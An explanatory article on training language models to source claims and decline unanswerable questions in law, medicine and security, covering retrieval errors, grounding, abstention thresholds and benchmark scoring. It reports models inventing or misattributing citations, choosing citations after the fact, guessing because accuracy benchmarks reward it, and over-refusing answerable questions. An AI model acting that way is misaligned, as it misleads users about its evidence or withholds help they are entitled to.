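# Training AI models to withhold claims they cannot source in law, medicine and security

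## What does it mean for a model to source a claim, or to decline?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from an enormous body of writing and retains much of what that writing contains, so a chatbot can name the capital of Peru without looking it up. It can also describe, in the same tone, a court case that never existed or an illness the patient never had. Such output is usually called hallucination. In law, medicine and computer security, where people may act on the answer, one proposed remedy is to train models to give a source for each claim and to withhold claims they cannot source. A claim here is the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check as true or false by itself, and a single paragraph may contain a dozen of them.

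### Memory and documents

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from training alone. The name comes from the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge is patchy because training optimises a model to predict the next fragment of text, which teaches it many facts but favours whatever is plausible (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). It also comes without references, because even a model that has learned a fact from ten thousand web pages has no list of those pages.

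Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives a model relevant documents before it writes. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the name for a system that joined a trained model to a separate store of text, which people could inspect and replace as facts changed. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a test of commercial legal research tools, compares answering without retrieval to a closed-book exam and answering with it to an open-book exam. A closed-book model gives the year of *Brown v. Board of Education* from memory, but for a more obscure case it may give a year that is plausible but wrong. An open-book system finds the case in a legal database, and the model writes its answer from the entry.

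Being good at recalling facts does not make a model good at keeping to a supplied document, or vice versa. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) scored fifteen models on both in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. OpenAI's o3 answered 57% of closed-book factual questions correctly but scored 36% on a test of whether long answers keep to a supplied document. GPT-5 mini scored 16% and 58% on the same tests. Newer models have since replaced these, but there is no obvious reason to think that strong recall now guarantees fidelity to a document.

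### From question to cited answer

A RAG system works in stages, and any of them can introduce an unsupported claim. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system of a kind common in industry, ran it on questions about subjects including companies, court judgments and hospital records, and traced its failures.

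Before anyone asks a question, the system splits its documents into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Splitting can separate a passage from context the search needs. One search missed a passage about typhoons in the Philippines because it contained only the words "the country", and the name was in a neighbouring passage. Passages that are too long can mislead the model. When a user asked how a cleaning company safeguarded its assets, the collection had no answer, but the passages contained so much loosely related material on risk management that the model built an answer from it.

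The system then converts the question into an embedding too, and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. This closeness only approximates relevance. When Leung and colleagues asked about fundraising at two companies, the top passages all concerned just one of them, and the answer presented an acquisition as fundraising. Magesh and colleagues argue that the search is even harder in law because a passage can match the wording of a question but come from the wrong jurisdiction or period.

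Many systems then have a second model re-sort the passages and keep the best few. This step can rank irrelevant passages highly. In one case, the documents did not include where a retail company's shares were traded, but some highly ranked passages mentioned New York, and the system answered that it was the New York Stock Exchange.

Finally, the model writes an answer using the question and the remaining passages. It may misread the passages, fall back on parametric knowledge, or invent something. One summary of a hospital record wrongly included a history of Parkinson's disease; the patient had been generally healthy before his symptoms began. In another case, the passages contained nothing on whether a firm had raised money in December 2018, and the model stated flatly that the firm had not. This kind of error is easy to miss because the model presents missing information as a fact about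 the world.

A model may choose a citation to fit an answer it has already written. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a small open model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then ran the question again. Although the passage that really supported the claim was still there, the citation moved to the doctored passage for between 9% and 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions. In one run, the citation for Heath Ledger playing the Joker moved from the article on Ledger to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) points out that even a citation that does support its claim may have played no part in producing it. A lawyer checking the claim can perhaps accept such a citation, but someone trying to learn why the model answered as it did cannot rely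 on it.

Some systems use another model to compare the draft with the passages and flag claims the passages do not support. These checkers also make mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues tested three leading models of 2024 as judges, using the best prompt they found for each, and the models passed 32% to 56% of the answers that people had marked as ungrounded.

Leung and colleagues ran 3,108 English questions, and 832 got wrong answers. Their automatic classifier attributed roughly 30% of the errors each to preparation, search and writing, and 7% to re-sorting. It matched human annotators on the stage at fault only 58% of the time, so this breakdown is rough. Still, it attributed just 34 of the errors to outright invention and 178 to misreading retrieved text, and most of the errors occurred when the system had documents to work from.

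Newer systems often search more than once. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such designs, distinguishes one-shot retrieval from systems that search again based on what they found, and from systems that also criticise and revise their evidence. *ITER* (2026) describes research agents that work in loops of this kind. Another search can recover a missed passage or fetch another misleading one.

### One legal question, five answers

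Magesh and colleagues use the question of whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage to distinguish two properties that discussions of hallucination often conflate. A claim is correct if it is true, whatever source comes with it, and grounded if the source given for it supports it.

| Answer | Correct? | Grounded? | Verdict of Magesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), which established the right | Yes | Yes | Accurate |
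| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which concerns police questioning | Yes | No: misgrounded | Hallucination |
| Yes, citing nothing | Yes | No: ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No, there is no such right | No | Not scored | Hallucination |
| The system declines to answer | Neither | Not scored | Incomplete |

The answer that cites *Miranda* makes the same true statement as the answer that cites nothing, but it is judged more harshly because it also falsely claims that *Miranda* supports the statement. A lawyer with the uncited answer at least knows that the research still has to be done. Real products make this kind of mistake, and the legal tools in the study hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the research tool Lexis+ AI offered a real case with a real citation, but another judge had written the opinion.

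"Grounded" has a looser meaning in computer science. Jacovi and colleagues call an answer grounded if the supplied document supports every claim in it that needs support, even where the document conflicts with what the model would otherwise have stated. Magesh and colleagues also require the document to be the governing authority, so a faithful report of a ruling from the wrong jurisdiction is misgrounded by their definition, though it meets the looser one. Developers can use the looser definition to test whether the writing model keeps to the document it was given, regardless of whether the search found the right one. The stricter definition tests search and writing together, as the combined product a law firm pays for.

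### What the sourcing rule lets through

The sourcing rule says that a model should not assert a claim unless it can give a source that supports it. Users mostly care whether a claim is true, which does not always match whether the model can source it.

| | A source supports the claim | No source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| True | Stated: the right exists, citing *Obergefell* | Withheld: the right exists, citing nothing or *Miranda* |
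| False | Stated: an overruled legal test, citing a decision that describes it | Withheld: no such right exists, citing nothing |

In one real example, Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions, from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a genuine decision that describes the *Casey* standard and that no court had overturned. A checker that only compared the answer with the cited text might well have passed it. The stricter legal sense of "grounded" would catch the error, but only if someone tracks which authorities still stand. That tracking has to be continuous because precedents keep being challenged. The Court turned away a request to overturn *Obergefell* in November 2025, according to This Was News' *News on November 10, 2025* (2025).

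*Miranda* belongs in the right-hand column because it doesn't support any claim about marriage. A cruder rule that required only a citation would accept that answer.

The number of true claims the rule blocks depends heavily on how well the model can search. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 76% of the closed-book questions correctly. Without search, the sourcing rule would have required it to withhold all of those correct answers. The benchmark only includes questions whose answers Wikipedia supports, so a decent search tool should let the model source many of them.

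This is why researchers define an answerable question by the documents at hand. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, count a question as answerable if the retrieved documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. The same question can become unanswerable after a worse search, and a model that then declines has done the right thing with what it had. Song and colleagues class any ungrounded answer as a hallucination, although they grant in a footnote that in many applications people want the model's own knowledge, with documents as a supplement. For a true but uncited claim, the legal study's milder label, "incomplete", seems fairer, because nobody has been misled about the evidence.

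### Ways to hold back

One of the court questions from Leung and colleagues concerned the sentences of two defendants, M. Cooper and Y. Nelson. The retrieved passages gave Cooper's sentence, four years, but not Nelson's. Under the sourcing rule, a model can decline the whole question, but then the user doesn't get the sourced answer about Cooper. It can also state Cooper's sentence and leave out Nelson's, add a figure for Nelson from parametric knowledge and mark it as unsourced, or ask the user for the missing judgment.

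The system in the trial gave Cooper's four-year sentence but nothing on Nelson, and it didn't note that anything was missing. Its makers rightly scored the answer as an error, because a reader could not tell whether the court had acquitted Nelson or the search had failed. Leaving out a claim works as withholding only if the user learns that something is missing.

Asking for clarification is appropriate when a question leaves out a fact the answer depends on. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives the example of the release date of the film *Casino Royale*, which depends on which version the user means. In a question about a drug dose, the missing fact might be the patient's weight.

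Declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence is generally called abstention, but studies define it differently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), treats it as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty, and counts "I can't answer, but I suppose..." as partial abstention. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026), the prompt for an automatic judge also accepts stated assumptions and objections to the question. Song and colleagues define a refusal more narrowly, as a response that contains no claims and no citations. The same hedged answer could therefore raise the abstention rate in one study and lower it in another, so anyone comparing published rates should check the definitions first. A claim marked as unsourced is hard to classify, because the model shows it to the user but doesn't vouch for it.

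### Lack of evidence and risk of harm

Models also decline for a different reason, to avoid helping someone do harm. Safety researchers call this "refusal", which can cause confusion because Magesh and colleagues and Song and colleagues use the same word when a model declines for lack of an answer.

Wen and colleagues separate the grounds for declining with three scores, each between 0 and 1. For a question *x* and a draft answer *y*, *a*(*x*) measures how answerable the question is, *c*(*x*, *y*) how confident the model is in the draft, and *h*(*x*, *y*) how well the question and draft fit human values, including safety. The system declines if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. For other cases, the designer chooses a formula that combines the scores, and this choice should reflect how harmful an error would be compared with declining.

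In this scheme, missing documents come under *a*, along with ambiguous questions. A model can therefore be confident and correct but still have to decline under the sourcing rule because it lacks a document to cite. Harm comes under *h*, where having a source makes no difference. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a front-door lock would still refuse if its search results included a locksmith's manual.

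The grounds for declining may be less separate inside a model. Itai and colleagues built pairs of questions that differed only in the feature that should make a model abstain: an ambiguous topic, an invented novel, or a harmful task. For each kind, they calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the paired questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model processed new questions. Adding it in the middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. The difference computed from one kind of question also shifted behaviour on the other kinds. Most of this work used one small model, Qwen3-4B, and the researchers altered internal activity directly rather than through training. But the results raise the possibility that teaching a model to decline when it lacks a source will also change how readily it refuses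 harmful requests. Developers would have to measure whether it refuses them more or less often.

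## When is declining better than answering?

A model that declines to answer avoids a possible error but gives up a possible right answer. C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off in papers of 1957 and 1970 on pattern recognition systems, such as machines that read characters, that could reject an unclear input instead of guessing. Under Chow's rule, the system rejects an input when the probability of the most likely answer is below a threshold, which depends on how harmful a rejection is compared with an error. Researchers now call the general approach selective prediction.

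### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system as a pair of functions. The function *f* produces an answer to each question *x*, and *g*(*x*) is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the system gives that answer instead of declining. Coverage is the average of *g*, which is the share of questions the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss on the questions it answers:

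*R* = E[*ℓ*(*f*(*X*), *Y*) · *g*(*X*)] / E[*g*(*X*)]

Here E means an average over questions, *Y* is the true answer, and *ℓ* is the loss. If every error has a loss of 1, selective risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers given. A system that receives 100 questions, answers 80 and gets 8 of those wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 10%.

*g* is usually a threshold on a confidence score. Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and risk, and these pairs trace the risk-coverage curve. If the score is informative, risk falls as the system answers less, because the answers it drops are mostly wrong. The curve is flat if the score is random, because declining then removes right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

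El-Yaniv and Wiener focused especially on the end of the curve where the system never errs. They assumed that a perfect rule exists among the candidates the system considers. If the number of candidates is finite, a system that answers only when every candidate that fits its training examples agrees will make no errors, and the share of questions it declines shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. But with infinitely many candidates, even simple ones that separate two classes with a straight line, the questions can be distributed so that a system that must never err has to decline all of them. Legal and medical questions don't come with a perfect rule, so anyone who demands zero errors there should expect the system to decline a large share of questions.

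There are several ways to balance the error rate against coverage, the share of questions the model answers. The approach that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* traces to Chow assigns a penalty to each outcome and minimises the total. A hospital that can't agree on penalties might instead cap the error rate and have the model answer as many questions as it can within that limit. Or it might cap the number of declined questions, which makes sense if only a few human experts are available to handle them.

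### The break-even point

Suppose that a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*L*. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is above 0 when *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so answering pays only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

If one error cancels out one right answer, *L* is 1 and the threshold is 50%, but if it cancels out nine, *L* is 9 and the threshold rises to 90%.

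Chow's version sets the penalty for an error at 1 and the penalty for a rejection at *d*, and the system answers when the chance of error is below *d*. The two versions are the same rule, with *d* = 1/(1 + *L*). Every answer the system gives has a chance of error below *d*, so its selective risk must also be below *d*. At *L* = 9, fewer than 10% of its answers should be wrong in the long run, if its probabilities are right.

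Declining can also harm the user. If that harm is worth *c* points, the threshold for answering drops to (*L* − *c*)/(1 + *L*). At *L* = 9, a one-point penalty for declining lowers the threshold from 90% to 80%.

### A thousand questions

An invented example shows when the sourcing rule helps. A system receives 1,000 questions. It finds a source for 700 of them and answers 95% of those correctly. For the other 300, it relies only on what it learned in training and answers 60% correctly.

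| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 845 | 155 | 0 | 15.5% | 690 | −550 |
| Decline without a source | 665 | 35 | 300 | 5% | 630 | 350 |

The sourcing rule prevents 120 errors and loses 180 right answers. It is better than answering when 120*L* is more than 180, so when *L* is more than 1.5. The threshold formula gives the same result, since 60% of the 300 withheld answers would have been right and *L*/(1 + *L*) is 60% when *L* is 1.5.

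The rule works here because sourced answers are more reliable than unsourced ones. If the unsourced answers had also been right 95% of the time, withholding them would have been better only above *L* = 19, and at that level the sourced answers should have been withheld too. The case for the rule therefore depends on how unreliable the unsourced answers are relative to the stakes, and it changes as models improve. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro got 76% of closed-book questions right. At that reliability, declining is better than answering only if *L* is above about 3.2.

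Having a source is also a crude signal of whether an answer is right, because it doesn't distinguish among the 300 unsourced answers. Suppose the system could pick out 100 of them that it gets right 96% of the time, leaving 200 that it gets right 42% of the time, for the same total of 180 right answers. If the system answers those 100 as well as the sourced questions, coverage rises from 70% to 80%, selective risk falls slightly, to 4.9%, and the score at *L* = 9 rises from 350 to 410. A strict sourcing rule gives up those 60 points, but it relies on a signal that an outsider can check by opening the document, unlike a model's confidence in its own memory.

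Designers can also grade the sources. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that splits a scientific claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true. A second model estimates how strongly each sentence of the evidence supports or contradicts each condition, and the system declines to answer if neither support nor contradiction clearly outweighs the other. In tests of six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions, accuracy differed only modestly between the models, but declining the low-confidence cases cut errors substantially while still leaving a moderate share of cases answered.

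Their confidence score has a weakness, though, because it depends only on whichever essential condition has the most one-sided evidence. On the biomedical questions, the system answers "yes" if the evidence supports one essential condition and contradicts none, so it can be very confident even when another essential condition has no support. The sourcing rule would not allow that, because it applies to each claim separately.

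### Why models learn to guess

Models guess a lot, even though declining is often the better choice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the way developers grade them. The paper was evidently the preprint of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in *Nature* with the same four authors, main theorems and survey of benchmarks.

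In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that after this stage the model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

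Later training could teach the model to admit these gaps, but most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This effectively sets both *L* and the threshold to 0, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than declining. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its average score on an ordinary benchmark would be higher than the 0 for declining.

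Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises accuracy scores when a search finds no clear answer. In the thousand-question example, a leaderboard based on accuracy would give 84.5% to the system that answers everything and 66.5% to the one that follows the sourcing rule. A developer who wanted to climb that leaderboard would have to drop the rule.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, has a model rate answers to real users' requests out of 10. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user should get a 3 or 4, and a fair one with factual errors should get a 5 or 6, so a made-up answer may score higher than an honest "I don't know".

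Accuracy can hide very large differences. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made more than three times as many errors. A penalty of just 0.1 per error would reverse the order. Even GPT-5-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered, and a program that always declined would have beaten both models at a penalty of *L* = 1 per error.

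### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and would give the penalty for an error. For a target *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the threshold formula solved for *L*. Targets of 50%, 75% and 90% therefore go with penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 version gives 2 for the 75% target, which is a slip.)

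Several national exams have penalized wrong answers, but telling the model the penalty is new. If the penalty is hidden, a harsh one favors cautious models and a mild one favors bold models, and developers can disagree about which is fair. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best at every level by adjusting how often it declines. Kalai and colleagues also want stated penalties added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because separate hallucination tests get little attention. Developers could use the same scoring for rewards in training.

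The *Nature* version tests whether this would change which methods look good. The researchers took a simple remedy for hallucination, in which a model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. They applied it to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. With Gemini, it reduced wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer looking only at accuracy would reject it, and the same was true for the other three models. When the questions stated the penalty, the remedy improved every model's score at all four penalties tested, from 0 to 9. (At a penalty of 0, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of declining.)

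This is good evidence that accuracy scores can discourage a useful remedy. It is weaker evidence about how much hallucination would fall if benchmarks changed, because the researchers didn't train any models under the new scoring. Even when told the penalty, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 without the remedy, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers. A hospital or law firm could set a threshold in its system's standing instructions, but a single number won't suit everything people ask there. Kalai and colleagues compare inventing the meaning of an acronym with inventing the capacity of a lift, where an error could do more harm.

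### When the confidence score is wrong

Every threshold so far depends on an accurate estimate of the system's chance of being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. A model that is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time will answer at *L* = 9 and lose two points per question on average.

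Models may be better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions than their behaviour suggests. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on questions that included reading passages without the answer and multi-step problems with a needed document removed. Before each model wrote anything, they measured how strongly it favoured words that begin an answer over words that begin an admission of ignorance. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this measure ranked them correctly about 81% of the time on average. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

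The researchers then trained a small classifier on activity in the parts of each model that most affected this choice. It chose correctly whether to answer 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own leaning did, and wrongly declined far less often. That fits the theory that models have learned to guess despite signs that they should not, although the study doesn't show that grading is the cause.

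### Conformal abstention

Another way to handle unreliable confidence is to set the threshold for declining from observed errors. Conformal abstention, which Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, needs a calibration set of questions with known answers and a score for each draft answer. The score might be how well repeated answers agree, much as in the remedy Kalai and colleagues tested. It doesn't have to be a true probability. A poor scoring method makes the system decline more often, but the guarantee on its error rate still holds.

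Say that a developer has 999 calibration questions and wants the system to answer wrongly on at most 5% of all the questions it receives. The developer finds the lowest threshold at which the system would give no more than 49 wrong answers on the calibration set. In general, with *n* calibration questions, *k* wrong answers and a target of *α*, the condition is

(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the system gets the next question wrong. When the new question is added to the other 999, there is a lowest threshold that allows at most 50 wrong answers among all 1,000. If the new question comes from the same source as the rest, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being one of those wrong answers is at most 5%. The developer's threshold left room for one more error, so it is at least as high as this one and allows no more wrong answers.

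The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the questions the system answers, which is the selective risk. A system that answers only a fifth of its questions could therefore meet a 5% limit even if a quarter of its answers are wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a system that is nearly perfect on common drugs could meet the limit and still be dangerous on rare ones.

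The proof also fails if new questions differ from the calibration set, because a new question is then no longer equally likely to be any of the 1,000. Suppose again that 30% of the invented system's questions have no source. If it answers everything, it is wrong 15.5% of the time, so a developer with a 16% limit could calibrate it and let it do so. If a new field of law then raises the share of unsourced questions to 70%, the overall error rate rises to 29.5%, almost twice the limit, even though the system is as accurate as before on both sourced and unsourced questions.

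Under the sourcing rule, the system would decline the extra unsourced questions, so its selective risk would stay at 5%. But the rule does not help if the sources themselves become less reliable. When the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, answers that cited it as current law became wrong, but a calibration set from 2021 would still have listed them as correct. To restore the guarantee, someone would have had to correct the old answers and recalibrate the system on questions like the ones people were then asking.

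## How can we tell whether a model withholds at the right times?

A careful model and one that declines at random can decline equally often, so an evaluator needs to know which questions the available documents can answer, as well as how many the model declines. Each response then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the documents can answer the question and whether the model answered or declined.

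| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | Warranted answer, though it may be wrong | Over-refusal |
| Unanswerable question | Unwarranted answer | Warranted abstention |

The over-refusal rate is the share of answerable questions that the model declines. The rate of unwarranted answering is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers. Song and colleagues use the terms "excessive refusal" and "over-responsiveness" instead.

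Suppose that 60 of 100 questions are answerable, and that a model declines 50: 35 unanswerable ones and 15 answerable ones. Its over-refusal rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. It answers 5 of the 40 unanswerable questions, or 12.5%. Many studies present the same counts as precision and recall, as Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, do. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, here 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. Abstention precision is the share of its abstentions that are warranted, here 35 out of 50, or 70%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

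F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This comes to 78%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so perfect recall can't make up for terrible precision.

A program that declined all 100 questions would have a precision of 40% and an F1 of 57%, but its recall would be 100%, which no model could beat. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, use recall as their main measure of whether edits to the training data made four small models abstain more. Recall can show that the models' behaviour changed, but a higher figure could mean better judgement or just more declining. Pan and colleagues trained a Llama model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer, then tested it on a mixture of known and unknown facts. It clearly achieved high recall just by declining more, since its precision was low. Its accuracy was 69.6%, compared with more than 87%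 for the models they had trained in other ways.

### Checking the citations

Even when a model is right to answer, its answer needs sources that support it. Song and colleagues check this with two measures from Gao and colleagues (2023). Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their cited passages support. Citation precision is the share of the answer's citations that help support the statements they are attached to.

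A program computes both recall and precision with an entailment model, which developers train on pairs of texts to decide whether the first implies the second. For recall, the program joins all the passages a statement cites and scores the statement 1 if the model classifies them as implying it, and 0 if it doesn't or if the statement has no citation. For precision, the program tests each citation separately. A citation fails if its passage doesn't imply the statement by itself and the other cited passages still imply it. Every citation also fails if the passages together don't imply the statement.

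An answer about same-sex marriage might contain four statements. One says that the Constitution protects the right and cites both *Obergefell* and *Miranda*. Another gives the date of the ruling and cites *Obergefell*. The other two cite nothing. Citations support two of the four statements, so citation recall is 50%. Of the three citations, only the one to *Miranda* doesn't support its statement, so citation precision is 67%.

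If the first statement had cited only *Miranda*, both measures would have fallen. An uncited statement lowers recall but doesn't affect precision. Together, the measures can therefore distinguish a misgrounded claim from a merely unsourced one, which a single "share of supported claims" can't. But neither measure detects a claim that accurately restates an overruled decision, as in the *Casey* example.

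### Trust-Score

Song and colleagues combine citation quality with the four-cell table in a measure called Trust-Score, which they published along with a method for training models to do better on it:

Trust-Score = (F1 for grounded refusals + F1 for answer correctness + F1 for citations) / 3

Trust-Score is the average of three parts, which measure correctness, grounded refusals and citations. The citation part is the harmonic mean of citation precision and recall. The refusal part is the average of two F1 scores, one for declining and one for answering. Two of the test sets show why it needs both. ASQA has 610 answerable questions and 338 unanswerable ones, while QAMPARI has 295 and 705. A program that declined every question would get an F1 for declining of 53% on ASQA and 83% on QAMPARI, even though it behaved the same way on both. Its F1 for answering would be 0, which halves those figures,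 and it would get nothing for correctness or citations, so its Trust-Score would be about 9% on ASQA and 14% on QAMPARI.

The correctness part counts only facts that a model could have taken from the documents. Suppose a reference answer contains four facts and the retrieved documents contain two of them. On an ordinary recall measure, a model that reports exactly those two gets 50%, and one that adds the other two from memory gets 100%. This rewards breaking the sourcing rule, since a model that follows it can't score above 50%. Song and colleagues divide by the two obtainable facts instead, which gives both models 100%. The model that added facts from memory then loses points for citations, because no document supports those facts.

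They average this score twice, once over the questions the model answered and once over the answerable questions. The first average falls when the model answers an unanswerable question, and the second falls when it declines an answerable one. F1 combines the two averages.

If we count only the obtainable facts, the answer that gave Cooper's sentence and skipped Nelson's without saying so would get full marks for correctness, because it contained every obtainable fact. Leung and colleagues scored that answer as an error.

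Because Trust-Score is a plain average of three parts, it can also hide large changes in them. A model whose citations improve by 30 points while its decisions about when to decline get 30 points worse has the same Trust-Score. A hospital choosing a system would do better to look at the parts. Song and colleagues examined them and found that GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet relied heavily on parametric knowledge even when given documents. Prompts meant to correct this tended to make models decline too much or answer too much.

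### What a "hallucination rate" counts

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures whether models decline questions they can't answer from memory. Unlike Trust-Score, it gives them no documents, and they have no search tool. The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in areas including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident and say that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the correct answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct.

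All these questions have answers, so the row for unanswerable questions becomes the row for questions the model can't get right. The hallucination rate is the share of that row on which the model gave a wrong answer:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and declined questions. Because it leaves out correct answers, it is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions. A cautious model gets 40 right and 6 wrong and declines 54, so its hallucination rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. A bold model gets 70 right and 15 wrong and declines 15, so its rate is 15 out of 30, or 50%. The share of given answers that are wrong, called selective risk, is 18% for the bold model (15 of 85) and 13% for the cautious one (6 of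 46).

The bold model gives 30 more right answers and 9 more wrong ones. If each error loses *L* times what a right answer gains, the cautious model is better only when 9*L* is more than 30, or *L* is above about 3.3. The bold model, with its 50% rate, therefore suits someone settling a pub quiz. The cautious model is better for drug doses, where one error could easily outweigh four right answers. At *L* = 9, though, both models would do worse than always declining.

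In autumn 2026, the published rates for leading models ranged from 4% to 59%. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. The October figures are detailed enough to calculate how many answers three of these models got wrong, and so to compare them at different stakes.

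| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Selective risk | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | about 4% | 46 | about 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | about 7% | 54 | about 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | about 21% | 48 | about −90 |

Carbon scores higher than Opus when the penalty for an error is more than about 0.6 times the credit for a right answer, as it would be in nearly any serious use where the model has no documents to consult. Argon has the lowest error rate of the three, but it scores higher than Carbon only if the penalty is at least roughly four times the credit.

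The rate can also rise without more errors. If the bold model learned the answers to five questions it used to decline, it would get 75 right, get 15 wrong and decline 10, and its rate would rise from 50% to 60%. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59%, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra, may partly reflect fewer questions it couldn't answer.

A model's measured rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15% in September. A month later, on a revised set of questions, it was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's rate had only gone from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) had dropped questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and repaired some that were ambiguous or had errors. Faulty questions may account for part of Argon's drop, because a model that rarely answers wrongly has few recorded errors, and a handful of bad answer keys can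 make up a large share of them.

Other tests use "hallucination rate" to mean different things, so these figures should not be ranked together. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra had gone from 4.2% to 2% within three hours. The 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found for legal research tools is a different measure, a share of all queries.

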